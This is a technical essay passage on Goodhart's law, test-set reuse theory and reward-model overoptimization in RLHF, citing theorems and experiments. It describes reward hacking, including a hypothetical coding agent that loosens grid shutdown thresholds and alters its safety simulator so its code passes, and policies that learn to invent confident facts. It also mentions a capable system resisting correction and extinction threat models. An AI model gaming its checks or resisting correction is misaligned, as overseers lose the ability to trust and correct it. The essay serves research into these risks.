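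Maier and colleagues' point about prediction is sound, and it applies to benchmarks too, since nobody calculated in advance that ImageNet rankings would hold up. But developers may still be able to detect a breaking point they couldn't predict. They can keep a second measure out of training and watch for it to diverge from the one used in training. Maier and colleagues would answer that a capable system may resist correction by then, but that is a further claim about what training produces.

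Their remedy of stopping early is also limited by the problem they identify, because a developer who does not know where the breaking point is cannot know how early to stop. Some imperfections of training may help, since a search that falls short of the maximum may never reach the extreme scores that the theorems describe.

### What the objection proves

The objection is a good reason not to predict confidently that strongly optimized systems will fail only mildly. That prediction assumes that the pattern seen under weak optimization continues under strong optimization, and benchmark results provide little evidence about whether it does. But the objection does not show that the failures will be severe, either.

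The conclusion that strong optimization fails badly needs a further premise. Roughly, optimization must push systems to a point where the grader scores seriously bad outcomes above good ones, the systems must be able to cause those outcomes, and people must fail to intervene in time.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out what the most extreme version would require. They examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. The argument they analyze has four premises:

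- people cannot specify their values perfectly;
- a misspecified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment;
- enough disruption would kill everyone;
- restrictions on the agent fail if it is powerful enough.

They distinguish this claim about the limit of optimization from a quantitative claim about how much optimization is needed to cause harm. Whether the benchmark results transfer to actual training runs depends on the quantitative claim.

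In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy accept that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually fix the objective. They still derive that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective defined by outcomes would cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

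A developer could patch that flaw, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The required amount is enormous when safe outcomes are rare and any given outcome is unlikely to be achievable, because the objective must identify many safe alternatives. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real preferences are probably more regular than that, and the theorem does not show how much the regularity would help.

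The same paper also proves a result in the other direction, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information about the designer's preferences can produce more value than an agent that knows nothing, provided that optimization pressure is low enough. In this model, then, a proxy can produce good results at low pressure and catastrophe at high pressure. The model does not give the level of pressure at which a real system would pass from one to the other.

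Training a system hard on a measure also doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues it. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, intensively to predict text, but it does not steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict. Marklund and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, assumes that the agent maximizes its proxy. When a trained system does fail, the proxy may not be the cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that investigators need to trace a failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some interaction among them.

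These theorems are open to the complaint that defenders of transfer make about worst-case bounds for test sets, which were correct but predicted practice poorly. Further progress depends on evidence about four points on which the sides part:

- Defenders expect the causes of the benign benchmark results to keep working under stronger optimization, while critics expect at least some of them to fail.
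- They disagree about whether training against a reward produces a small, correctable gap or eventually makes the system worse at what people want.
- Defenders see an agent searching for a high score as a faster version of the research community, while critics expect it to find ways of scoring that researchers would not have used.
- They also disagree about whether enough independent checks exist, and remain independent for long enough, to catch a failure before it does serious harm.

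## Why benchmark reuse did little harm, and whether the reasons hold under training

Researchers have found far less damage from test-set reuse than worst-case theory allowed. Between 2015 and 2021, theorists proposed five explanations, four of them in papers that Moritz Hardt co-wrote. Each depends on a condition that researchers may have met without trying. If the same conditions hold when developers train a network on the reward itself, the benign results have a good chance of transferring. A small made-up test shows what the explanations have to account for.

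### One test set used in three ways

Suppose a test has *n* = 10,000 yes/no items, and the correct answers come from coin flips. No model can do better than 50% on fresh items, so every point above 50% on this test is a sampling gap.

The mildest way to exploit the test is to score *k* = 1,000 models that answer at random and keep the best one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a random model beats 50% by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). The expected number of models that do so is at most *k* times as large, and this falls to one at

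*t* = √(ln *k* / 2*n*).

For 1,000 models, *t* is 0.019, so the formula gives a best score of about 51.9%. This is a slight overestimate, as the true average is nearer 51.6%. Even for a million models, the formula gives only 52.6%.

A cheat can gain much more from the same 1,000 scores by combining the models. Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack in *The Ladder* (2015). In a slightly stronger version, the cheat reverses every answer of each model that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 models on each item.

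The reversals make every model slightly better than chance on this test. A random score has a standard deviation of half a point and lies 0.4 points from 50% on average, so after the reversals each vote is right with probability 0.504. On a typical item, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, with a standard deviation of about 16. The number of right votes falls below 500, a quarter of a standard deviation under the average, about 40% of the time, so the majority vote scores about 60%. As long as *k* is well below *n*, the gain is roughly √(*k*/*n*)/π, so it grows with the square root of the number of models instead of the square root of the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 models, the vote would score about 79%.

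In the published attack, the cheat discards the models that score below half, which would give about 57% here. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 coin-flip labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, but the final vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

The third way is to train on the answers. A network with enough parameters can memorize all 10,000 and score 100%. In a control experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, models reached 100% on the image benchmarks, including one with only 1,285 parameters that memorized about 736 examples. On the three language benchmarks, every model reached at least 98.9%. Choosing the best of 30 models by test score achieved at most 9.6% of the improvement that training on the test examples made possible, and at most 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

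Picking and voting use the same 1,000 scores, but voting gains about five times as much. How badly people overfit a test set therefore depends more on what they do with the scores than on how many times they look at it. Training on the labels has a further advantage because it uses the answer to each item, while a leaderboard shows only totals.

### Responding only to clear improvements

The Ladder is Blum and Hardt's design for a leaderboard that withstands the boosting attack. If a submission beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best score. A cheat who submits 1,000 random models then learns almost nothing about most of them. Only about seven will set a new record, so the cheat has about seven useful models to combine instead of 1,000.

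Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the displayed best score grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the cheat uses. The proof counts the possible feedback. With a margin of η, the displayed score can improve at most about 1/η times, so a short list of the improvements and when they happened contains everything the cheat has learned. Because there are few possible lists, there are few possible submissions, and the bound for models fixed in advance, which grows slowly with the number of models, applies to all of them.

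This guarantee is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of more than 15 points. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where the bias was no larger than chance would produce among the same number of random models. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder, and the ranking hardly changed.

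The Ladder tracks only the best model's score instead of trying to score every model accurately. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), no efficient method can keep every score even roughly valid for more than about *n*² adaptive requests, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard.

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not use the Ladder algorithm, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may in effect follow it by habit. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model is well above the previous best get the same protection the algorithm provides. This is plausible in a field where people copy big improvements and forget small ones. But Blum and Hardt do not measure how often researchers behave this way, and an improvement of a tenth of a point can be enough to claim a record.

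### Models that make the same mistakes

If two models tend to misclassify the same images, and one scores a point too high because the test set happens to contain few of them, the other probably does too. Picking the higher-scoring model therefore adds little further inflation to the reported score.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured how often pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image. Across 66 models, this happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models' mistakes had been independent. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of images correctly and failed on the same 4.7%.

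The researchers then calculated how many models, fixed in advance, one could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of its true value. The standard calculation allows about 257,000 models. Taking the models' similarity into account allows about four times as many. The number rises to 100 million if one also assumes that some images are easy for every model and that the models make mistakes independently on the rest. This assumption is false, because real models also share mistakes on the hard images, but Mania and colleagues think the error probably makes their figure too low.

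Similarity between models can also help when people choose models adaptively, but the requirement is stricter. Each score could change which model they try next, so a long series of choices has an enormous number of possible outcomes. The guarantee improves only if a much smaller set of models closely resembles all the models they might have tried. In one favorable case, they can safely test the square of the usual number of models. The researchers also studied an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, which uses earlier results to decide what to try. Its 20 highest-scoring designs agreed with one another on 97.6% of images.

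The boosting attack uses models that are as different as possible. Random models agree on only half the items, so each model's votes provide separate information about the answers. If all 1,000 models agreed on nearly every item, combining their votes would add almost nothing.

Of the five explanations, model similarity has the best direct evidence, because Mania and colleagues measured it on the benchmarks in question. They did not establish why the models are so similar. A likely reason is that researchers train on the same data and reuse one another's designs.

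### Many possible answers

A total score reveals less about each answer when each question has many options. On a yes/no test, a model that does slightly worse than chance is as useful to someone gaming the test as one that does slightly better, because they can flip its answers. With 1,000 classes, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that on a test of *n* examples with *m* equally likely classes, *k* scores can raise accuracy above chance by at most about √(*k* log *n* / *nm*), as long as *k* is small compared with *n*/*m*. Reaching a given inflation therefore takes at least roughly *m* times as many scores as on a yes/no test. Naming one of *m* classes takes only log₂ *m* bits, so the extra information in each label does not by itself explain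 the difference.

The theorem assumes that the attacker starts with no knowledge of the answers, which is unrealistic for ImageNet. Feldman and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a good published model. For most images, the right class is among the model's top few guesses, so the attacker can ignore the other classes. If the attacker considers only the top two guesses, the problem is almost a yes/no test again. Their best attack inflated accuracy by about 3 points, using 5,000 scores on 50,000 images. In the coin-flip example, the same ratio of scores to items gives 10 points. The gain is smaller here partly because a good model is already right about most images, which leaves fewer for the attacker to correct.

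Honest researchers would not accidentally carry out an attack that gains 3 points after 5,000 carefully designed submissions. But a large number of classes cannot fully explain the benign results. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the language benchmarks that Fregonara and colleagues used have two, yet tuning on their test sets inflated scores by less than 3 points.

The protection also depends on the leaderboard showing only overall accuracy. If it marked each item right or wrong, one submission to a yes/no test would reveal every answer.

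### Analysts with limited memory

The boosting attack requires the cheat to remember all 1,000 scores and weight them equally. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies analysts who cannot or do not do this. An analyst here is any person or program that requests scores and uses them to decide what to try next.

A progressive analyst gives old results less and less weight. Formally, whenever a new result arrives, the difference that earlier results made to the analyst's state of knowledge shrinks by a factor λ, which is less than 1. After *t* requests, each returning *d* numbers, the error is at most about

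√(*K d* log *t* / *n*),

where *K* depends on λ and roughly measures how many recent results still matter. If λ stays well below 1, the number of requests enters only through its logarithm. As λ approaches 1, *K* grows until the bound is as bad as the worst case.

A conservative analyst instead relies on early results, so new ones eventually have no effect. The error is then at most about (*K d* log *t*)^(1/4)/√*n*. This guarantee requires the test server to add a little random noise to its answers, which public benchmarks do not do.

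Zrnic and Hardt compare these habits to well-known human biases toward recent or early evidence. But they prove that looking only at the last few results gives no protection by itself, because an analyst can encode older results in the design of the next request. Researchers who build on published code may do something similar, since the code preserves choices that scored well earlier, even if nobody remembers the scores.

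In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) consider the short-memory hypothesis interesting but untestable. They also object that the many-classes theorem concerns an unnatural distribution of examples. Their objection to the work on model similarity is that it is hard to verify whether models make independent mistakes on hard images. This affects the figure of 100 million models but not the fourfold improvement.

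### Models with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's own explanation does not require any assumption about how researchers behave. If *b* bits are enough to describe a model, it is one of at most 2^*b* possible models. Replacing *k* with 2^*b* in the formula for picking the best model gives a limit on the sampling gap of

√(*b* ln 2 / 2*n*),

however the researchers arrived at the model. The only requirement is that they settle the rules for reading descriptions without using the test set.

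Applied to the coin-flip test, this separates the three ways of using it:

| Use of the test | Bits needed to describe the result | Limit on inflation | Approximate inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 1,000 random models | 10, to say which one | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Combine the 1,000 models by vote | 1,000, to say which to reverse | 19 points | 10 points |
| Memorize the answers | 10,000, one for each answer | none below the maximum | 50 points |

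The first two rows assume that the reader of the description can regenerate the random models. The limit depends on how much information about the test set ends up in the model, not on how many scores anyone requested.

Theorists knew the formula long before, but most considered it useless for neural networks, because describing a modern network's millions of parameters takes far more bits than there are test examples. Arora and Zhang proposed leaving out the parameters and describing only a recipe that lets somebody else train an equally good model, starting from different random parameters and using the public training set.

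The length of the recipe depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The expert knows everything discovered before then and nothing since. An instruction to train "with momentum 0.9" is short because momentum is an older technique. Batch normalization came later and might have become popular partly by doing well on ImageNet, so the recipe has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

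Arora and Zhang worked this out for ResNet-152, a leading ImageNet model of its time. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right class is not among the model's five best guesses, is 4.49% on 50,000 images. If the expert already knows the design of AlexNet, which its developers may have settled without using these images, the recipe takes 426 bits. The model's true error is then at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence. Without AlexNet, and with a less generous way of counting the English words, the recipe takes 1,032 bits and the limit rises to 9.49%. For DenseNet-264, another ImageNet model, the measured error is 5.29% and the limits range from 8.08% to 10.35%. (These limits come from a sharper formula for models with low error.)

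These figures are upper limits, so they are consistent with the much smaller overfitting that replications suggest. They allow the true error to be up to twice the measured error, but they do rule out that the test results were mostly illusory.

### Whether the conditions hold when a network trains on the reward

When a network trains on the reward, the scores change its parameters, not only the training recipe. The table compares the conditions behind the five explanations with what happens under this kind of training.

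| Explanation | Condition | When a network trains on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder | The optimizer ignores small improvements | Fails, because training adds up small and noisy differences |
| Similar models | All the models that might result make much the same mistakes | Holds over short stretches, with no guarantee over a long run |
| Many classes | Only total scores are visible, and many answers are plausible | The first part fails, and the second varies with the task |
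| Limited memory | Old results fade, or new ones stop mattering | Partly holds, but the guarantee is empty for large networks |
| Short description | The scores influence only a short recipe | Fails if one counts parameters, and is uncertain if one counts information received |

The Ladder's condition fails most clearly, because training methods for language models use every score, however small the difference. They make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely, as *bits per sample* describes. The boosting attack works similarly. It keeps the models that do better than average, reverses the others and adds up the results, so many scores that are each weak evidence can together be strong evidence.

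Networks stay similar over short stretches of training because each update changes them only slightly. Mania and colleagues included snapshots from different stages of training among their CIFAR-10 models and found that these were also highly similar. But those networks were learning from the training set, so the test labels could not make them differ. If a network can memorize its test examples, different labels would have produced a different network. The possible results of training are then as varied as the possible labels, and no small collection of models contains a close match for each one.

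Reward training normally scores each answer separately, so it lacks the protection of showing only totals. Open-ended tasks do have so many possible answers that learning one is wrong reveals little. *bits per sample* gives the example of learning to complete "The sky is" by trial and error, which could take on the order of 100,000 guesses, about one for each word in the model's vocabulary. But a pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to a few plausible answers, which helps training in the same way that a good published model helped the attackers in Feldman and colleagues' experiment.

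Limited memory is the only explanation whose authors extend it to gradient training. Zrnic and Hardt show that gradient descent is a conservative analyst if its steps shrink over time, as they do in many training runs. This also holds for constant steps if the function being minimized is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They offer this as a reason gradient descent overfits less than one might expect from a procedure that adapts at every step.

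However, gradient descent receives one number for every parameter at each request, so *d* in the formula is the number of parameters. For a billion parameters and 10,000 examples, *d*^(1/4)/√*n* is already about 1.8, before counting the other factors. An error in accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a bound this large guarantees nothing. The loss functions of neural networks also lack the required bowl shape. The theorem for shrinking steps further assumes that the analyst's state has limited precision, as numbers in a computer do. Zrnic and Hardt prove that without this assumption, an analyst whose steps shrink can overfit as badly as any other. In practice, Fregonara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models memorized the test examples even though their training recipe shrinks the steps over time.

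Critics of transfer are therefore right that most of these protections do not carry over, but losing them does not necessarily cause harm. Ordinary training on labeled examples breaks the same conditions and produces a large sampling gap on those examples. Arora and Zhang note that a typical network fits its training set almost perfectly, while the 66 ImageNet models in the similarity study averaged about 76% on test images. Nobody regards this gap of more than 20 points as a disaster, because developers judge the model by its test score.

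Developers who train on a reward can do the same by keeping some tasks out of training and scoring the model on them with the same grader. They can also use each task only once, so that the model's reward on a task, recorded before the update, is a fair estimate of its reward on other new tasks. The sampling gap is therefore easy to measure under reward training as long as there are fresh tasks, even though the theoretical protections fail.

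### How much information a reward carries

Defenders of transfer can object that counting parameters is misleading, because overfitting depends on how much information about the examples gets into the parameters, and a reward may supply very little. If the reward for a long piece of work is only "right" or "wrong", each attempt supplies at most one bit.

Several published estimates support this. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, provides up to log₂ *V* bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word and *V* is the vocabulary size. That is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the standard argument that in reinforcement learning, a single bit may have to cover an attempt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency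 of RL for Frontier Models* treats more than 10,000 tokens per attempt as reasonable for early reasoning models, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

The verdict on each attempt supplies at most one bit, and it supplies that much only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the average verdict supplies about 0.08 bits, because failure was nearly certain.

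*sft v rl* (2025) reports a similar estimate for a complete training run, made by John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each gives at most about 320,000 bits. Schulman used this to explain why developers can do such training with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. The smallest version adds about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, which is still far more than 320,000 bits would seem to require. In the *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) experiments, LoRA matched training of the full network on mathematics problems, even at its smallest size.

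This is a good reason to think that reward training memorizes much less than its parameter count allows, but it does not restore the guarantee. With 320,000 bits and 10,000 problems, the description-length formula gives a limit of more than 300 percentage points. A limit of 5 points would allow the run only about 72 bits. Each attempt provides little information, but over hundreds of thousands of attempts on the same problems, the rewards amount to 32 bits per problem. One bit per item is enough to memorize the coin-flip test.

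The true gap is probably much smaller than the formula allows. Thirty-two verdicts on the same problem are partly redundant, and much of what the model learns from them may apply to mathematics problems in general. But the number of bits doesn't measure what the model learns, so it can't be used to confirm this.

Training feedback may also come to carry more information, because developers regard the shortage as a defect. *STRIDE* (2026) points out that a single number cannot distinguish between different reasoning errors, so it doesn't show a model where or why it went wrong. Its remedy is written feedback on each step. If that approach spreads, the argument from scarce information will apply to fewer training runs.

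A few bits of information can also change a model's behavior a lot, for better or worse. Ten bits are enough to choose one model out of 1,000, and the chosen model may behave quite differently from the other 999. Reinforcement learning can have large effects even though it receives so little information, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* asks why it works at all.

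### Why none of this limits the proxy gap

All five explanations concern the sampling gap. They take the grader as given and place no limit on the proxy gap.

Suppose the program that grades the coin-flip test has a bug and accepts any answer that ends with two spaces. A model that always adds two spaces scores 100% on the test. It also scores 100% on fresh items, so its sampling gap is zero, although it cannot predict a coin flip. None of the five protections would stop it. The Ladder would display its score because the improvement is large and is real as the grader measures it. One short sentence describes the model. If one of the 1,000 random models happened to add the spaces, picking the model with the highest score would select it.

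A weak search can therefore fully exploit a proxy gap if one of the candidates already does. ImageNet researchers avoided this because of what they built their models to do and because the labels were mostly correct, not because of anything in the theory of test-set reuse.

A reward model's mistakes are also part of the proxy gap, even when they come from training on too few human ratings. The reward model will make the same kinds of mistakes on fresh prompts, so a policy that exploits them can keep its high score there.

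## What happens when a model is trained against a learned reward

The theory of test-set reuse gives no upper bound on the harm a reward model's mistakes can do, so researchers have had to measure it. Most of their experiments concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant. In these experiments the trained model usually improves at first, then levels off or gets worse while its reward keeps rising.

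### Fitting the reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is typically another language model with an added output that gives a single number instead of text.

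The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

A one-point lead means a 73% predicted chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring option, and a three-point lead means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so with a three-point lead, the penalty is about 0.05 if the person chose the higher-scoring option and about 3.05 if they didn't.

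The comparisons cover only the kinds of answers the starting model tends to write. Optimization tends to produce very different answers, and on those the reward model is extrapolating.

### Optimizing against it

The simplest method is best-of-*n* sampling, which changes no parameters. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

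Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the parameters of the language model, which researchers call the policy in this setting, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quantity they maximize is

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the KL divergence, take an answer that the trained model writes, find how many times more likely it has become, and take the natural logarithm. The average over the trained model's answers is the divergence in nats. If every answer it writes has become 1,000 times more likely, the divergence is about 6.9 nats.

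For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n* and equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what happens when a model is optimized against a learned reward. Having people judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. Its score, called the gold reward, stood in for the true goal. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, without giving the optimizer access to the gold reward and, in most runs, without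 a KL penalty.

The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. This later stage is called overoptimization. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that two simple formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* describes the early gains, and *b* describes how quickly they erode. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000.

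The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large.

As reward models got larger, *b* fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than a smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. This is mildly reassuring if more capable models are expected to exploit a reward model faster, though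 the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall on extremal failures, in which the answers move outside the range where the proxy was accurate. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps raising its score for length even after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it only slows the gains.

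The experiment leaves out one source of error, the difference between people's labels and what they really want. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and they warn that the trends may not hold for models that can.

### A worked example

Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25. These values are only illustrative, but they show the shape of the best-of-*n* curve.

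| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats. With the best of 10,000 answers, it is about a fifth below that peak, roughly the same as with the best of 10. The selected answer remains better than an ordinary one until 16 nats.

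However, KL divergences in nats are not directly comparable between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Some changes to a model, such as a habit of phrasing that the reward model ignores, add to the divergence without affecting either reward. A well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. A reinforcement learning run at 16 nats has therefore not necessarily lost all its gains.

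When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward. The increase in proxy reward is therefore a better guide to optimization pressure across methods than the model's distance from its starting point.

### Whether a leaderboard is like best-of-*n*

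People who choose from a leaderboard pick the highest scorer among finished candidates, much as in best-of-*n*. If 10,000 submissions were independent draws from one source, picking the best would amount to the same 8.2 nats, well past the peak in the example. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, selection alone made the gold reward fall, so critics of transfer cannot explain the benign benchmark results merely by calling selection weak.

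Part of the difference is that best-of-*n* makes a separate choice for every prompt. Choosing the best of 10,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts uses 8.2 nats per prompt, or 8,200 nats in total. A leaderboard makes one choice for all its test examples together, so the same 8.2 nats are spread across the whole test.

Errors in the score matter more. When the noise is normal and independent, the real share of a gain in the proxy equals the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the proxy. If the submissions' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the draw of test examples adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the real share is 25/25.16, or more than 99%. Here *b* is practically zero and the curve has no peak.

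The comparison with best-of-*n* understates how far benchmark competition can move from its starting point. Researchers build on earlier winners, so later submissions are not drawn from the original distribution, and the community can move much further than 8.2 nats from it. It has mostly moved toward better models because the labels were mostly right. Best-of-*n* still describes how people select models, and the comparison suggests that the benign results are due more to good graders than to a shortage of candidates.

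### Overoptimization without a reward model

Developers can also train the policy directly on the comparisons. The exact solution to the objective with the KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for the reward in the formula for fitting a reward model, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

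Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of β, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. The models' win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted this pattern well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted it about equally well.

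With a loose penalty, models often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, before they had trained on any comparison twice. Memorizing repeated examples therefore cannot explain the later decline. The larger models were less prone to overoptimization, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or none. This may be compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding about policy size, because under these methods a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

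The usual training statistics were of little use in detecting the decline. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implied reward predicted preferences was almost unrelated to its win rate. A developer would have needed a separate judgment of the summaries to notice that they were getting worse.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

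√min(ln *M*, *K*).

In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards. A budget of *K* nats then limits the gain to √(2*K*) standard deviations, however good the data. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers and give no information about the rest, and the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows only as √(log *n*). The gain can't exceed the lower of these two limits.

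To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. Growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted almost as well as the formula, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

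Under this law, doubling the useful KL budget requires squaring the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. Extra data can therefore postpone overoptimization, but each further delay requires much more of it. The theory does not explain why the gold reward falls after the peak. The researchers approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers and left actual policy training and human preferences to later work.

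### Measurements from late 2026

The most detailed recent measurements show a large gap between proxy and gold reward but little overall decline in gold reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using a standard KL penalty. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

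The gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, and its largest drop from its peak was 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which most of Gao and colleagues' runs lacked. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the drop was 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties.

With better reward models, more of the proxy gain was real. For the best of 64 answers, the share that was not real fell from 42% when the reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

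The average stayed stable, but there were serious failures on particular kinds of question. The researchers asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Policies trained against a Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% for the two starting models. Policies trained against a Llama reward model invented details much less often, but they left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer. In the worst group, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

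Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident specifics and the Llama one to displays of diligence, and the policies learned to produce whatever scored better. Optimization increased the errors that raised the score. Neither reward model properly penalized sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave it extra reward, and it did not increase.

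These policies are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those models. The experiments are still evidence against the defenders' expectation of a gap of a few points. The plateau is also evidence against the claim that more optimization soon undoes all the gains.

### When errors leave real gains

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines which errors in a proxy do damage. It models the proxy as the goal plus an error and studies the candidates with the highest proxy scores. If the error is independent of the goal, the damage depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

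| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | It rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law (heavy tail) | It rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

When very large errors are extremely rare, a very high score usually requires both a good candidate and some luck. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause of a very high score is one enormous error unrelated to the candidate's quality.

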